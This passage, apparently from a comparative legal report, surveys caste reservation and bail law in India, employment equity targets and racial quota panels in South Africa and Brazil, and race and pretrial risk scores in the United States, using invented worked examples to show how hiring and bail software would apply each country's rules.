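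*Indra Sawhney* also excluded the better-off members of the OBCs, known as the "creamy layer". Reddy gave the example of a man from a carpenter caste who earns good money as a carpenter in the Middle East. His income alone should not disqualify his children, but if he came to own a factory and employ others, his social position would change. The present rules exclude the children of senior officials, judges and colonels, among others. They also exclude families with an income of at least 800,000 rupees for three years in a row, not counting salaries and farm income.

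The judges also ruled against reservation in promotions. Parliament amended the constitution to undo that part of the decision, as Bhaskar and Kumar recount in *Promotions, Creamy Layer, and the Reservation Debate*. The Ministry of Personnel, Public Grievances and Pensions gives the resulting reserved shares of promotions as 15 percent for the Scheduled Castes and 7.5 percent for the Scheduled Tribes. No promotions are reserved for OBCs.

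### The 2022 and 2024 rulings

The quota for the economically weaker sections departs from *Indra Sawhney* by resting on poverty alone and by taking the total past 50 percent. Parliament created it by constitutional amendment, so its opponents had to show that the amendment destroyed the constitution's "basic structure". The Supreme Court of India rejected their challenge by three votes to two in *Janhit Abhiyan versus Union of India* (2022). Justice Maheshwari, in the majority, held that the 50 percent ceiling was "not inflexible" and in any case applied only to the older quotas.

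The hardest question was why a poor Dalit could not compete for a post set aside for the poor. Maheshwari answered that each quota works by excluding everyone else, and that Dalits already had their own quota. The two dissenters objected that most of India's poor belonged to the excluded groups. The majority's answer is unconvincing because the quotas compensate for different things. The Scheduled Caste quota responds to exclusion by caste, and its existence does not make a Dalit family any less poor.

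The quota also serves families who are not very poor. A family can qualify with an income below 800,000 rupees, the same threshold above which an OBC family counts as rich, although the quota's test includes salaries and farm income and the OBC test does not. Families with at least five acres of farmland or a flat of at least 1,000 square feet are disqualified.

Punjab gave half of its Scheduled Caste posts to two groups, the Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs, but a 2004 ruling treated the Scheduled Castes as a single class that no state could divide. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories*, a seven-judge bench overruled that decision by six to one in 2024. A state may now favour some Scheduled Castes over others, but it must show with evidence that they are more disadvantaged and less well represented than the rest. It may not reserve all the Scheduled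 Caste posts for them or allot a separate share to every caste.

Justice Trivedi dissented, arguing that only Parliament may alter the list of Scheduled Castes and that dividing the benefits amounts to tampering with it. Justice Gavai went further than the case required and urged governments to exclude a creamy layer from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes too, which the central government declined to do. In 2025, Telangana became one of the first states to use the new power when it split its 15 percent share for Scheduled Castes into portions of 1, 9 and 5 percent.

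### The invented employer as an Indian ministry

Suppose the invented employer is a central ministry filling 20 new posts by examination. Group B consists of applicants from the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and the OBCs below the creamy layer. The model roster leaves ten posts open to all, reserves nine for group B and reserves one for a group A applicant from a poorer family.

The ministry gives the ten open posts to the ten highest scorers. The two strongest B applicants may be among them, depending on how far above 80 points they scored. If both are, group B gets 11 of the 20 posts, and if neither is, it gets nine. In either case, the ministry has to accept applicants with fewer than 77 points to fill the reserved posts, while rejecting A applicants with 81.

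The software has to follow these steps in order. If it fills the reserved posts first, the two strongest B applicants take two of them, and group B never gets more than nine posts. This error breaks the rule on merit and can leave group B with two fewer jobs, even though the quota is the same.

An American public employer that did this would almost certainly violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and filling posts by score at two different cut-offs would also conflict with the 1991 ban. In the EU the rule would fail under *Abrahamsson*. In India it is ordinary administration, but the ministry's managers cannot create preferences of their own. They could not add 5 points to every B applicant's score for the open posts, where one standard applies to everyone, or set aside 15 of the 20 posts for group B.

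### Private employers and the caste census

Private companies have no caste quota to fill, because Article 16 covers only posts under the state. Reservation does apply to state-owned companies and banks. The Department of Personnel & Training also tells ministries to require it of grant-funded voluntary organisations that have more than 20 regular employees and get at least half of their running costs from the central government.

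India has no general statute against caste discrimination in private hiring. A 1955 law makes it a crime to refuse someone a job because of "untouchability", and a wage law in force since November 2025 bans sex discrimination in recruitment. The Supreme Court recognised indirect discrimination in 2021, but in a case that women officers brought against the army rather than a private employer. A private company could therefore give Dalit applicants a 5-point bonus with less legal risk than an American company would face, but those applicants would also have little recourse if the company's software quietly screened them out.

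Dalit and OBC politicians have long demanded quotas in private companies. Others want to lift the ceiling on quotas, which the opposition Congress party promised to do in 2024. After a state survey found that backward classes made up 63 percent of Bihar's population, the state raised its caste quotas to 65 percent, above the ceiling. Its High Court struck down the increase in 2024.

National estimates of the OBC population have relied on the 1931 census, because India's censuses since independence have counted the Scheduled Castes and Tribes but not other castes. The next census is due to ask everyone's caste, and Pramanick expects this to influence debates on reservation (*Can A Country Question Its Caste?*, 2026). The government published the questions in August 2026 and scheduled the count for September in snow-bound areas and for 2027 elsewhere, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027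 to collect caste details for first time* (2026).

The newspaper's sources said that census-takers would probably write down whatever people answered instead of choosing from a list of castes. Opposition leaders quoted in Bhardwaj's *Is Caste Census Only In Name?* (2026) want prepared lists for each state. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, argues that the data will be unusable for OBCs, the people the census was meant to make visible. A 2011 survey without a fixed list collected some 4.6 million different caste names, which supports this concern. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, points out that "OBC" is an administrative category, so officials would still have to match each answer to a government list.

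### Bail for women, children and the sick

About 77 percent of India's prisoners are awaiting trial, according to *When Exceptions Swallow The Rule* (Yadav, 2025). The criminal procedure code that took effect in 2024 includes a rule that is meant to reduce this share and is neutral between groups. Under this rule, courts should release most defendants who have spent half of the maximum sentence in custody, or a third if it is their first offence. Exceptions include crimes punishable by death or life imprisonment.

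Another section, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, explicitly sets different bail rules for some groups. Lower courts may not normally grant bail if there are reasonable grounds to think the defendant guilty of a crime punishable by death or life imprisonment, but they may if the defendant is a woman, a child, or a sick or infirm person. The constitution permits this because it allows special provision for women and children. In *Satender Kumar Antil v. CBI* (2022), the Supreme Court also gave the practical reason that many small children live in prison with their mothers.

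Courts have disagreed most about a similar exception in the law on money laundering. In *Saumya Chaurasia* (2023), the Supreme Court refused bail to a senior civil servant. It said judges should be sympathetic to women and the young, whom criminals might use as scapegoats. But it added that the word "may" in the exception gave judges a choice, and that well-placed women commit crimes too. A High Court then refused bail to the politician K. Kavitha, partly because she was educated and not vulnerable. The Supreme Court released her in 2024, holding that education does not exclude a woman from the exception.

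Under the two decisions, every woman is eligible for the preference, but none receives it automatically. A program that took a fixed number of points off every woman's risk score would apply the preference automatically. It would also misstate the reason for the rule, which is based on vulnerability and family duties, not on women being less likely to flee.

### No anticipatory bail for caste atrocities

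Indian courts can grant "anticipatory bail", an order made before any arrest that requires the police to release the person if they are arrested. A 1989 law denies it to people accused of atrocities against members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. These offences include violence, humiliation and the seizure of land, and only someone from outside those groups can commit them. The bar therefore depends on the group of both the accused and the victim.

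The Supreme Court upheld the bar on anticipatory bail in *State of Madhya Pradesh v. Balothia* (1995). The judges reasoned that the accused are often powerful locally and, if free, could terrorise the victims and prevent a prosecution. In 2018 two judges decided that people were abusing the law. They allowed anticipatory bail where a complaint looked baseless or malicious, and required an inquiry and official approval before certain steps. Dalit organisations held nationwide protests, and Parliament restored the bar within months. The Court withdrew most of its directions in 2019.

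In *Prathvi Raj Chauhan v. Union of India* (2020), the Court upheld the restored bar but kept one exception, which lets judges grant anticipatory bail if the complaint, taken at face value, does not describe an offence under the Act. It kept that exception narrow in *Kiran v. Rajkumar Jivraj Jain* (2025), where it cancelled anticipatory bail because the High Court had weighed the evidence as if at trial.

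Neither of these bail rules makes release easier for a Dalit defendant. Lima and colleagues described a program that favoured marginalised defendants. Indian law has a precedent for favouring women in this way, but not for favouring a caste. The constitution allows special provisions for the "advancement" of disadvantaged castes, but it is doubtful that the word covers lenient bail.

### What researchers know about algorithms in India

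For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 people and studied how organisations in India use AI. They concluded that the usual methods for making algorithms fair rest on Western assumptions about data, groups and remedies. One assumption is that data represent people reliably. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time, and women and tribal communities were over-represented in that half. Family members also often shared a phone, so a profile built from one device could mix data from several people.

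The usual American categories of race and sex also leave out caste and religion, which a program can infer from surnames or neighbourhoods. India's established remedy, reservation, does not fit American tests. If group B gets 11 posts in the invented ministry, group A's selection rate is 55 percent of group B's, which is lawful in India but fails the four-fifths rule.

Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adjusting a model for Indian groups may be "window dressing" when its makers are distant from the people it affects. Their interviews cannot measure how often algorithms cause harm, but they give good reasons to doubt that a model which passes an American fairness test is fair in India.

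In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases using a series of simple tests, to predict bail decisions from Hindi court documents. They compared its predictions for text features associated with Hindus and with Muslims. The rates of predicted bail differed by 23.7 percentage points, so if the model predicted bail in 60 of 100 cases for one group, it would do so in about 36 of 100 for the other.

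The gap measures this model's behaviour and is poor evidence of how judges behave, because comparing selection rates ignores the charges and a simple model can exaggerate a weak pattern in its data. A gap that large would still be alarming in a working system. In *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, Elliott Ash and colleagues studied judges directly, using millions of criminal cases from 2010 to 2018, and found almost no sign that they favoured defendants of their own religion or sex. This doesn't rule out a bias against Muslims shared by Hindu and Muslim judges.

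Later work has focused on accuracy. *IBPS* (2025) presents the Indian Bail Prediction System, which predicts bail outcomes and writes a legal justification for each. It was built on 150,430 High Court bail judgments, with notes on the defendant's age, health, criminal history and time in custody. Models that had also learned the relevant statutes did significantly better than those that had not, including on cases that legal experts had labelled independently. In principle, the system could apply the exception for women and the sick. But a fluent justification could make it harder to notice when the system repeats an unfair pattern in past decisions.

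In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala barred the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings or decide orders, including orders on bail.

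## South Africa and Brazil: racial targets and quotas in employment

The intended beneficiaries of affirmative action make up most of the population in both South Africa and Brazil. South Africa requires employers with 50 or more staff to pursue numerical targets but bans quotas. Brazil reserves a share of federal posts by quota and lets private companies decide whether to adopt their own. In Brazil, a panel also looks at candidates who say they are Black and decides whether to accept the claim.

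### South Africa: preference as part of equality

Apartheid, the system of racial rule that ended in 1994, kept Black South Africans out of skilled and senior jobs by law. Section 9 of the constitution now forbids unfair discrimination. Section 9(2) says that equality includes "the full and equal enjoyment of all rights and freedoms", and lets the state take measures to protect or advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. The constitution treats these measures as part of equality, whereas EU law treats positive action as an exception to equal treatment.

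The leading case, *Minister of Finance and Other v Van Heerden* (2004), concerned pensions for members of parliament. Frederik van Heerden had sat in the last apartheid parliament and kept his seat in 1994. For the next five years, the state paid 10 percent of salary into a new pension fund for members like him, most of whom already had a generous older pension, and 17 or 20 percent for newcomers. The Constitutional Court upheld the difference and set a three-part test. A measure must target people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination, be designed to protect or advance them, and promote the achievement of equality.

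A measure that passes is not unfair discrimination, and courts do not presume that it is. The state need not prove that helping one group required giving another less. The measure need only be reasonably likely to succeed, and it may benefit a few people who were not disadvantaged if the overwhelming majority were. The judges expressly declined to adopt the "strict scrutiny" that American courts apply to racial preferences. But they said a measure may not abuse power or do such "substantial and undue harm" to those it excludes that it threatens the goal of a non-racial society.

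South Africa's Employment Equity Act of 1998 requires larger employers to adopt an equity plan for "designated groups": Black people (defined as Africans, Coloureds and Indians), women and people with disabilities. "Coloured" is the South African term for a community of mixed ancestry. Employers may use preferential treatment and numerical goals but not quotas, and they may not create an absolute barrier to anyone's employment or promotion. Beneficiaries must be "suitably qualified", which can mean able to learn the job within a reasonable time.

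### Barnard's promotion

Renate Barnard, a White police captain, applied in 2005 to become a superintendent in a national unit that investigated complaints. She came first in the interviews with 86.67 percent, well ahead of the only Black man on the shortlist, but the police left the post unfilled. When a similar post came up in 2006, she came first again, 7.33 points ahead of an African captain, and the interviewers recommended her. The National Commissioner appointed nobody, saying that promoting her would not make the ranks more representative and that the post was not critical.

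All the judges sided with the police in *South African Police Service v Solidarity obo Barnard* (2014), though they wrote four separate judgments. Barnard had accepted that the police's equity plan was valid, so the majority asked only whether the commissioner had applied it lawfully, which meant that his decision had to be at least rationally connected to the plan's aims. The majority found that it was, because white women were markedly over-represented at that level. Three judges wanted a stricter standard of fairness, under which an employer must give adequate reasons for a decision based on race. They thought the commissioner's decision met it, if only because of the over-representation.

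The decision's weak point is that the commissioner also passed over two qualified Black candidates, so nobody was promoted. He had left the post open for a later candidate, but the police eventually withdrew it. In *I am not a number! I am a free man!*, Louw (2015) attacks the Act's "obsession with demographic representivity" and considers its affirmative action scheme unconstitutional. That criticism is strongest in a case like Barnard's, where the target limited one group without immediately helping another.

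Two years later, in *Solidarity v Department of Correctional Services* (2016), the Constitutional Court applied the same reasoning to Black applicants. The prisons department had refused posts in the Western Cape to several Coloured employees because Coloured men, or women in general, were already over-represented. The Court held that an employer may refuse a candidate of any race or sex on this ground. But seven of the ten employees won, because the department had used only national figures when the Act also required it to consider the region's population. The national figures gave Coloured people a target of 8.8 percent, although they are the largest group in the Western Cape, or close to it.

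The judges let the targets themselves stand. They held that the targets were not quotas, because the department's head could depart from them for scarce skills or operational needs and had done so 13 times in that province. Most of those exceptions had favoured Coloured candidates.

### The sector targets of 2025

Until 2025 each employer chose its own targets. An amendment then gave the labour minister power to set them for whole sectors, after consulting each sector and taking advice from the Commission for Employment Equity. The minister must publish a draft and allow at least 30 days for comment, and the text on Acts Online lets targets differ by occupational level, sub-sector and region. The first set covers five years and 18 sectors, according to Polity's *Publication of the two sets of Employment Equity Regulations* (2025). It applies to the four upper occupational levels, from skilled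 technical staff to top management.

Employers with 50 or more staff must align their own annual targets with the sector's. Smaller employers no longer have to file plans or reports. An employer that misses a target can rely on any of seven grounds in the regulations, which Acts Online reproduces:

- too few vacancies to recruit for
- too few opportunities for promotion
- too few suitable candidates from the designated groups
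- a court order or an award by the state's labour dispute commission
- the transfer of a business
- a merger or acquisition
- the effect of economic conditions on the business

Webber Wentzel's *Heightened responsibilities for employers* points out that the employer has to prove its excuse with documents. The government also wants to make a certificate of compliance a condition of state contracts. It lists the relevant section as in force since January 2025, but the annotated text of the *Employment Equity Act, 1998* marks it as not yet in force.

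Opponents have so far failed to stop the targets. The employers' association NEASA and the business lobby Sakeliga asked the High Court to suspend the targets, but it refused in August 2025, partly because employers can justify missing them. The Constitutional Court dismissed the groups' last attempt to get a suspension on 22 May 2026, according to the South African Government's *Minister Nomakhosazana Meth welcomes Constitutional Court dismissal of Part A* (2026). The Constitutional Court expressed no opinion on whether the minister's power is constitutional, a question still before the High Court.

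The Democratic Alliance, the second-largest party in the governing coalition, has brought a separate challenge. It argues that demographic targets discriminate particularly against Coloured and Indian people in some provinces, as Legalbrief's *Judgment reserved in employment equity case* (2025) reports. The court heard the case in May 2025 and appears not to have ruled since.

South African employers may not apply even a valid target rigidly. Polity's *South Africa Labour Court warns against rigid application of employment equity targets* (2026) describes a government department that re-advertised a post instead of giving it to Ms Benjamin. The department could not show that it had considered whether a suitable candidate from an under-represented group was likely to apply. The court held that the department should therefore have decided on merit, and awarded her 12 months' pay. Under *Barnard*,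 an employer may wait for a more representative appointment, but after this ruling it needs some reason to expect one.

### When the majority benefits

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in 1974 that judges need not be very suspicious when a White majority votes to disadvantage itself, because it can always change its mind. The same reasoning counts against racial preferences in South Africa, where White people are about 8 percent of the workforce and cannot vote the targets away. Courts there have more reason to watch for abuse. The usual reply is that White South Africans lost political power in 1994 but kept most of their economic power. In *Van Heerden*, the court accepted this reply, but its limit on undue harm leaves judges some room to protect the minority.

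The burden also falls differently, because the group losing posts is much smaller than the group gaining them. In an invented workforce of 1,000 people, 80 are White and hold 56 of the 100 top posts. If ten of those 56 posts pass to Black managers, White workers lose one post for every eight of them, while the other 920 workers gain one for every 92. White workers therefore have a strong reason to feel the change, while Black workers may hardly notice it. Even then, a White worker would be about ten times as likely as anyone else to hold a top post.

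South Africa's Black majority includes many people who are no longer poor. India excludes the better-off "creamy layer" from its quota for the Other Backward Classes, but South Africa's Employment Equity Act has no such test, so an employer can meet its target by hiring the children of Black executives. India's 50 percent ceiling on quotas could not work in South Africa, because a workforce that resembled the population would be more than 90 percent Black.

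### Brazil's quota for federal posts

Brazil never had apartheid, but it received more enslaved Africans than any other country and abolished slavery only in 1888. In the 2022 census, 45 percent of Brazilians called themselves *pardo* (brown or mixed) and 10 percent *preto* (black). The law counts both as *negro*, translated here as Black.

In 2014, Brazil passed a ten-year law reserving 20 percent of posts for Black candidates in federal recruitment competitions that offered at least three posts. As in India, a Black candidate whose marks earn an unreserved post does not count toward the quota. If too few Black candidates pass, the remaining reserved posts go to other candidates, whereas India would keep them unfilled.

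The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in 2017, in a case the Brazilian bar association brought to settle doubts about it. Justice Barroso, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that formal equality was not enough in a society where racism shapes people's opportunities. He did not think the quota abandoned merit, since everyone still had to pass the exam. The Court also told agencies not to split up their vacancies to avoid the quota. It allowed them to check candidates' declarations, provided they respected human dignity and gave candidates a chance to defend themselves.

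When the quota's ten-year term ended in 2024, the Court kept it in force until Congress could act. A law of June 2025 raised the reserved share to 30 percent and extended it to Indigenous people and *quilombolas*, members of communities that trace their origins to people who escaped slavery. A decree divides the total into 25 percent for Black candidates, 3 percent for Indigenous candidates and 2 percent for *quilombolas*. The law also covers temporary contracts and any competition with at least two posts.

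### How the panels decide who is Black

At first, agencies largely accepted candidates' own statements of their race. People soon complained that candidates who looked White had claimed reserved posts, including in the exam for diplomats. The government began to require checks in 2016 and issued detailed rules in 2018. Later versions of the rules have kept the same general outline.

Candidates declare their colour when they register. Those who do well enough in the exam then appear before a panel of five people, who must be of varied sex, colour and, if possible, region of birth. The agency films the meeting, and anyone who refuses to be filmed loses their claim to a reserved post. The panel considers only the candidate's appearance on the day, chiefly skin colour, hair and facial features. It ignores old photographs, earlier certificates and the race of the candidate's parents.

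The members deliberate in private and give written reasons. If they have a reasonable doubt, the candidate's own declaration prevails. A rejected candidate can appeal to three other people, who review the film, the reasons and the candidate's arguments. Under the 2018 rules, rejected candidates were eliminated from the whole competition, even if they had made an honest mistake. Since 2023, those who acted in good faith have been able to continue in the open list if their marks are high enough.

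Critics call the panels racial tribunals. In 2007 the University of Brasília, which then judged applicants from photographs, accepted one identical twin as Black and rejected the other. In 2016 a federal institute in Pará published a scoring sheet that included gums and skull shape, then withdrew it after protests. Another objection comes from the sociologist Edward Telles. His analysis of a national survey, *Racial Ambiguity Among the Brazilian Population* (2002), found that interviewers and respondents agreed on whether the respondent was white, brown or black in 79 percent of cases. Some of the disagreements do not matter for the quota, which treats brown and black as one category. But interviewers tended to classify educated people who called themselves brown as white, and many candidates for federal posts have degrees.

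Defenders answer that the panel judges candidates by their appearance, as people who discriminate do. The sociologist Oracy Nogueira argued in the 1950s that prejudice depends on a person's looks in Brazil and on ancestry in the United States. By this reasoning, a man who looks White but has a Black grandmother has no claim to a remedy, since he may never have suffered for his ancestry. Defenders add that, without checks, White candidates would take posts meant for others.

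The reply is a better justification for judging by appearance than for trusting any one judgement. Panels are reasonably good at catching candidates whom nobody would take for Black. They are much less reliable when a candidate's appearance is ambiguous, as is common in Brazil. In those cases, giving candidates the benefit of the doubt matters more than who sits on the panel.

### Magazine Luiza's trainees

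Private companies in Brazil have no racial quota to fill. In September 2020 Magazine Luiza, one of the country's largest retailers, announced that its next trainee programme for future managers would accept only Black applicants. About half of its staff but only 16 percent of its managers were Black. More than 20,000 people applied, and the company hired about 20.

Labour prosecutors received complaints of discrimination against White applicants and dismissed them. A federal public defender then sued for 10 million reais, although colleagues in the same institution publicly supported the programme. The strongest point against the company was that the constitution forbids employers to use different hiring criteria because of colour. In its favour, a 2010 statute on racial equality requires the state to encourage affirmative action by private employers. A labour court in Brasília rejected the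 claim in 2022.

The programme reserved every place, twice the share that Kaiser Aluminum set aside for Black workers in Louisiana. But those 20 or so places were a tiny part of hiring at a company with tens of thousands of employees, and White graduates could still apply for its other jobs. An American company that copied the programme today would almost certainly lose in court.

### Evidence on effects

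White people's share of top management in South Africa is still up to seven times their share of the workforce, according to the employment equity commission's figures for 2026, reported in Bizcommunity's *EE reporting falls while workplace transformation stalls at top levels*. These figures cannot show what the Act achieved, because nobody knows what employers would have done without it. They are also hard to compare with earlier years, because the number of employers reporting fell by 48.4 percent. One likely reason for the fall is that small employers no longer have to report.

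Rulof Burger and Rachel Jafta came closer to measuring an effect in *Affirmative Action in South Africa* (2010). They used national household surveys to estimate how much of the racial gap in jobs and wages could not be explained by education and similar characteristics. This unexplained part should have shrunk if employers had begun to favour Black workers, but it hardly did, and any gains went to a small minority of highly skilled people. The method cannot separate the Act's effect from the effects of other changes after apartheid, and the study predates the sector targets by 15 years.

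In Brazil, the best-documented finding is that agencies often avoided the quota. Luiz Mello and Ubiratan Resende (2019) reviewed the recruitment notices for lecturers at 63 federal universities between June 2014 and January 2018. Only about 5 percent of the roughly 15,000 posts were reserved, a quarter of the intended share. Departments mostly advertised one or two posts at a time, and the law applied only when there were at least three. This practice explains why the Supreme Court objected to splitting vacancies and why Congress lowered the threshold. The study covers only lecturers, so it is weak evidence about larger competitions.

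Quotas can also change how people describe themselves. The University of Brasília introduced a racial quota in 2004. Andrew Francis and Maria Tannuri-Pianto studied its applicants and students in *Endogenous Race in Brazil* (2013) and concluded that the quota made some people more likely to identify as Black. Part of the change appeared to be misrepresentation and part a real change of identity. An agency that relies only on self-declared race may therefore overstate how many people from the disadvantaged group it has recruited.

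### The invented employer in both countries

Suppose first that the invented employer is a South African company with 200 staff, group A is White men, group B is African, and Africans are under-represented in the job. A tie-break is lawful if it follows the company's equity plan. The 5-point bonus, which Congress banned in the United States, also has reasonable legal support because the Act permits preferential treatment. The group B applicants with 77 points must be suitably qualified, and the bonus must be rationally linked to the company's plan.

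The quota of half is unlawful if it is rigid, but the same figure would be acceptable as a numerical target. Which one it is depends on how the software works. If the program always stops at ten A applicants, it applies a quota, whatever the plan calls it. The company would need a person with authority to make exceptions, and records showing that this person sometimes makes them. It could also interview fewer than 20 people and keep looking, as the police did, but since the Benjamin ruling it should be able to say whom it expects to find.

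Now suppose the employer is a Brazilian ministry filling 20 posts by examination, and every applicant has passed. The 2014 law left 16 posts open and reserved four. The 16 applicants with more than 80 points would take the open posts, and the four B applicants with exactly 80 would take the reserved ones, the same list that the tie-break produces. The 2025 law reserves six posts. If group B contains suitable candidates from all three protected groups, it will get between six and eight posts, depending on how far above 80 its two strongest members scored.

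The federal law provides no bonus, but the state of São Paulo has used one in its own competitions. A 2018 decree multiplies the score of each Black or Indigenous candidate by 1 + *d*, where

*d* = (average of the other candidates − average of Black and Indigenous candidates) / average of Black and Indigenous candidates.

If group A averaged 76 and group B averaged 72, *d* would be 4/72, or about 0.056. A group B applicant with 77 points would rise to 81.3 and pass the two group A applicants with 81. The bonus shrinks as the gap closes and disappears when the averages are equal. The formula corrects for the whole gap, whatever caused it.

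### How a program would know a person's group

Software can apply these rules only if it has data on each person's group. South African employees declare their race on an official form. If they refuse or give inaccurate information, the employer may rely on "reliable historical and existing data". No current statute defines who is African or Coloured. The categories come largely from a 1950 law under which officials classified everyone by appearance and by how the community regarded them. Parliament repealed that law in 1991, but reports under the Employment Equity Act still use the four main labels.

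Racial categories can still lead to disputes. In 2020 the Western Cape's education department charged a teacher, Glen Snyman, with fraud for describing himself as an African man in a job application. Officials regarded him as Coloured. The department dropped the case after a public outcry. Chinese South Africans had to go to court to establish that they count as Black under the Act. The court ruled in their favour in 2008, on the grounds that apartheid had discriminated against them too.

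South African privacy law restricts the use of data on race but exempts measures that help disadvantaged people, so an employer can lawfully give its software a candidate's declared race, which French employers ordinarily cannot do. Inferring race from surnames, addresses or photographs is an easy alternative, but a bad one in both South Africa and Brazil. A South African surname may have come from a slave-owner or a spouse. A program trained on the past decisions of Brazil's verification panels would repeat their inconsistencies without giving candidates a hearing or reasons, both of which the Brazilian Supreme Court's conditions seem to require. A cautious designer would have the program use the declared race and leave any dispute to people.

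### Brazil's limit on predicting crime

Brazil's rules on AI in the courts would probably prohibit the bail program that Lima and colleagues described. In March 2025, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, adopted Resolution 615. It prohibits courts from using systems that assess the traits or behaviour of individuals or groups to predict crimes, or the likelihood of reoffending, as grounds for judicial decisions. The ban applies to the prediction itself, regardless of whether the program favours marginalised defendants, privileged defendants or neither.

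## Bail in the United States: risk scores and race

Judges in much of the United States receive a risk score, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, before they decide on bail. Brazil does not allow its judges to rely on such predictions. The American scores don't use race as an input, but Black defendants still get higher scores on average because they tend to have longer criminal records, and policing accounts for an unknown part of that difference. One proposal would allow defendants from groups that police have watched more closely to be released at higher scores than other defendants. This would probably violate the Constitution, and estimates of how much crime it would add depend heavily on their assumptions.

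### How a record becomes a score

After an arrest, court staff look up the defendant's record and enter it into a scoring tool. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. It produces one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. Each state or county decides what to recommend at each score, such as release with text message reminders or with regular check-ins. The judge sees the recommendation and can ignore it.

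Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reviewed the tools in common use and found that all exclude race. They also examined 264,379 New York City cases of Black and White men arrested between 2008 and 2013 and released before trial. On average, the Black men had 2.3 earlier misdemeanour convictions, compared with 1.1 for the White men, and had missed twice as many court dates. Police rearrested 30 percent of the Black men and 19 percent of the White men before their cases ended.

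Heavier policing distorts risk scores in two ways. It lengthens people's records, and it adds to the rearrests that designers use to decide how much weight to give a record. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union calculated that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as White Americans to be arrested for marijuana possession in 2018, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates.

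The racial distortion in arrest data is probably smaller for serious violence. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report. The paper's own data came from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a tool called COMPAS that scores defendants from 1 to 10. Police later rearrested 60 percent of White defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants who scored 7. Statisticians call a score calibrated when defendants who receive the same score are rearrested at about the same rate whatever their race.

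A calibrated risk score can still be unfair. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, Black defendants reoffend less often than White defendants with the same score and the same arrest rate. A tool can also be calibrated even if it ignores information about one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of White defendants would reoffend. The tool gives Black defendants risk scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but gives every White defendant a score of 20 percent. If the court jails everyone who scores above 30 percent, it jails some Black defendants and no White ones, even though the scores are correct on average.

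A tool's mistakes may also differ by race. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, estimated that Virginia's tool almost never flags defendants who would have appeared in court and stayed out of trouble. But they estimated that the share it flags among defendants who would have missed court or got into trouble differs by race.

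### A separate cut-off for one group

In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and a court detains everyone whose risk score reaches a shared cut-off. It detains 250 people from group A and 400 from group B. The court then raises the cut-off by one step for group B alone, which releases 100 more people. Police would rearrest 35 of them before trial.

Suppose also that 60 of the detained A defendants have the same score as those 100 people, and that police would rearrest 21 of them, the same proportion.

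| Rule (invented example) | Detained from A | Detained from B | Extra rearrests | Extra releases without a rearrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared cut-off | 250 | 400 | – | – |
| One step higher for B only | 250 | 300 | 35 | 65 |
| One step higher for both | 190 | 300 | 56 | 104 |

The separate cut-off mainly benefits the 65 B defendants who would otherwise have been jailed even though they would not have been rearrested. The other 35 also go free, at least until their rearrest. Any victims of those 35 bear the harm, and many of them may also belong to group B, since people often commit crimes close to home. No A defendant is worse off than before, but 60 stay in jail with a score that would free a B defendant, and 39 of those 60 would not have been rearrested either.

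Raising the cut-off for everyone removes that complaint and releases more people, but does little about the ratio between the groups. Group B's detention rate is 1.6 times group A's before the change and almost 1.6 times afterwards. New Jersey had a similar experience when it adopted the Public Safety Assessment and almost stopped using money bail in 2017. Its jails held about 6,000 fewer people on a day in October 2018 than on the same day in 2012, but Black people made up 54 percent of inmates on both dates. (Some of the fall came before the reform.)

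### Correction or unequal treatment

Corbett-Davies and colleagues express the decision as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and *c* the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. Detention is worthwhile when

*p* ≥ *c*.

If *c* is 0.25, the court is willing to jail four people to prevent one crime. When *p* is accurate and *c* is the same for everyone, the formula gives a single cut-off. Anyone who wants separate cut-offs for different groups therefore has to argue that *p* is wrong for one group or that *c* differs between groups.

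The argument from over-policing concerns *p*. Suppose that 10 of the 35 rearrests in the invented example would be for minor offences that police overlook in group A's neighbourhoods. If the 100 people were policed as group A is, their risk would be 25 percent. The court already releases group A defendants one step below the shared cut-off. If those defendants also have a risk of 25 percent, the separate cut-off treats people of equal risk the same, and its supporters can fairly call it a correction.

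But if police would have made all 35 arrests in any neighbourhood, the 100 people are as risky as the 60 A defendants who stay in jail, and are free only because of their group. Opponents call this unequal treatment, and on those facts they are right. The dispute is partly about numbers that courts rarely have, because nobody records the offences that police overlook. A court probably has less to correct if it considers only violent crime than if it counts every arrest.

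Zhang (2022) defends lower scores for over-policed groups on other grounds, in a philosophical article that shares the main title *Affirmative Algorithms* with Ho and Xiang's. Zhang argues that fairness depends on how a decision affects people's access to basic capabilities, and that in an unjust society this effect differs by race, so equal accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. In the formula, this amounts to giving *c* a higher value for Black defendants, because detention harms them more.

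The harm of pretrial detention varies at least as much between individuals as between racial groups, which makes race an imprecise guide to it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that jailing the only carer of several children does more harm than jailing someone with no children. A court that asked about children, work and rent could help a poor White father, and would have no reason to favour a wealthy Black defendant. But judges have little time to ask, which is the best argument for using race as a rough substitute for those questions. Yang and Dobbie cite an estimate that the average first hearing in New York City lasts six minutes.

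### The cost in crime

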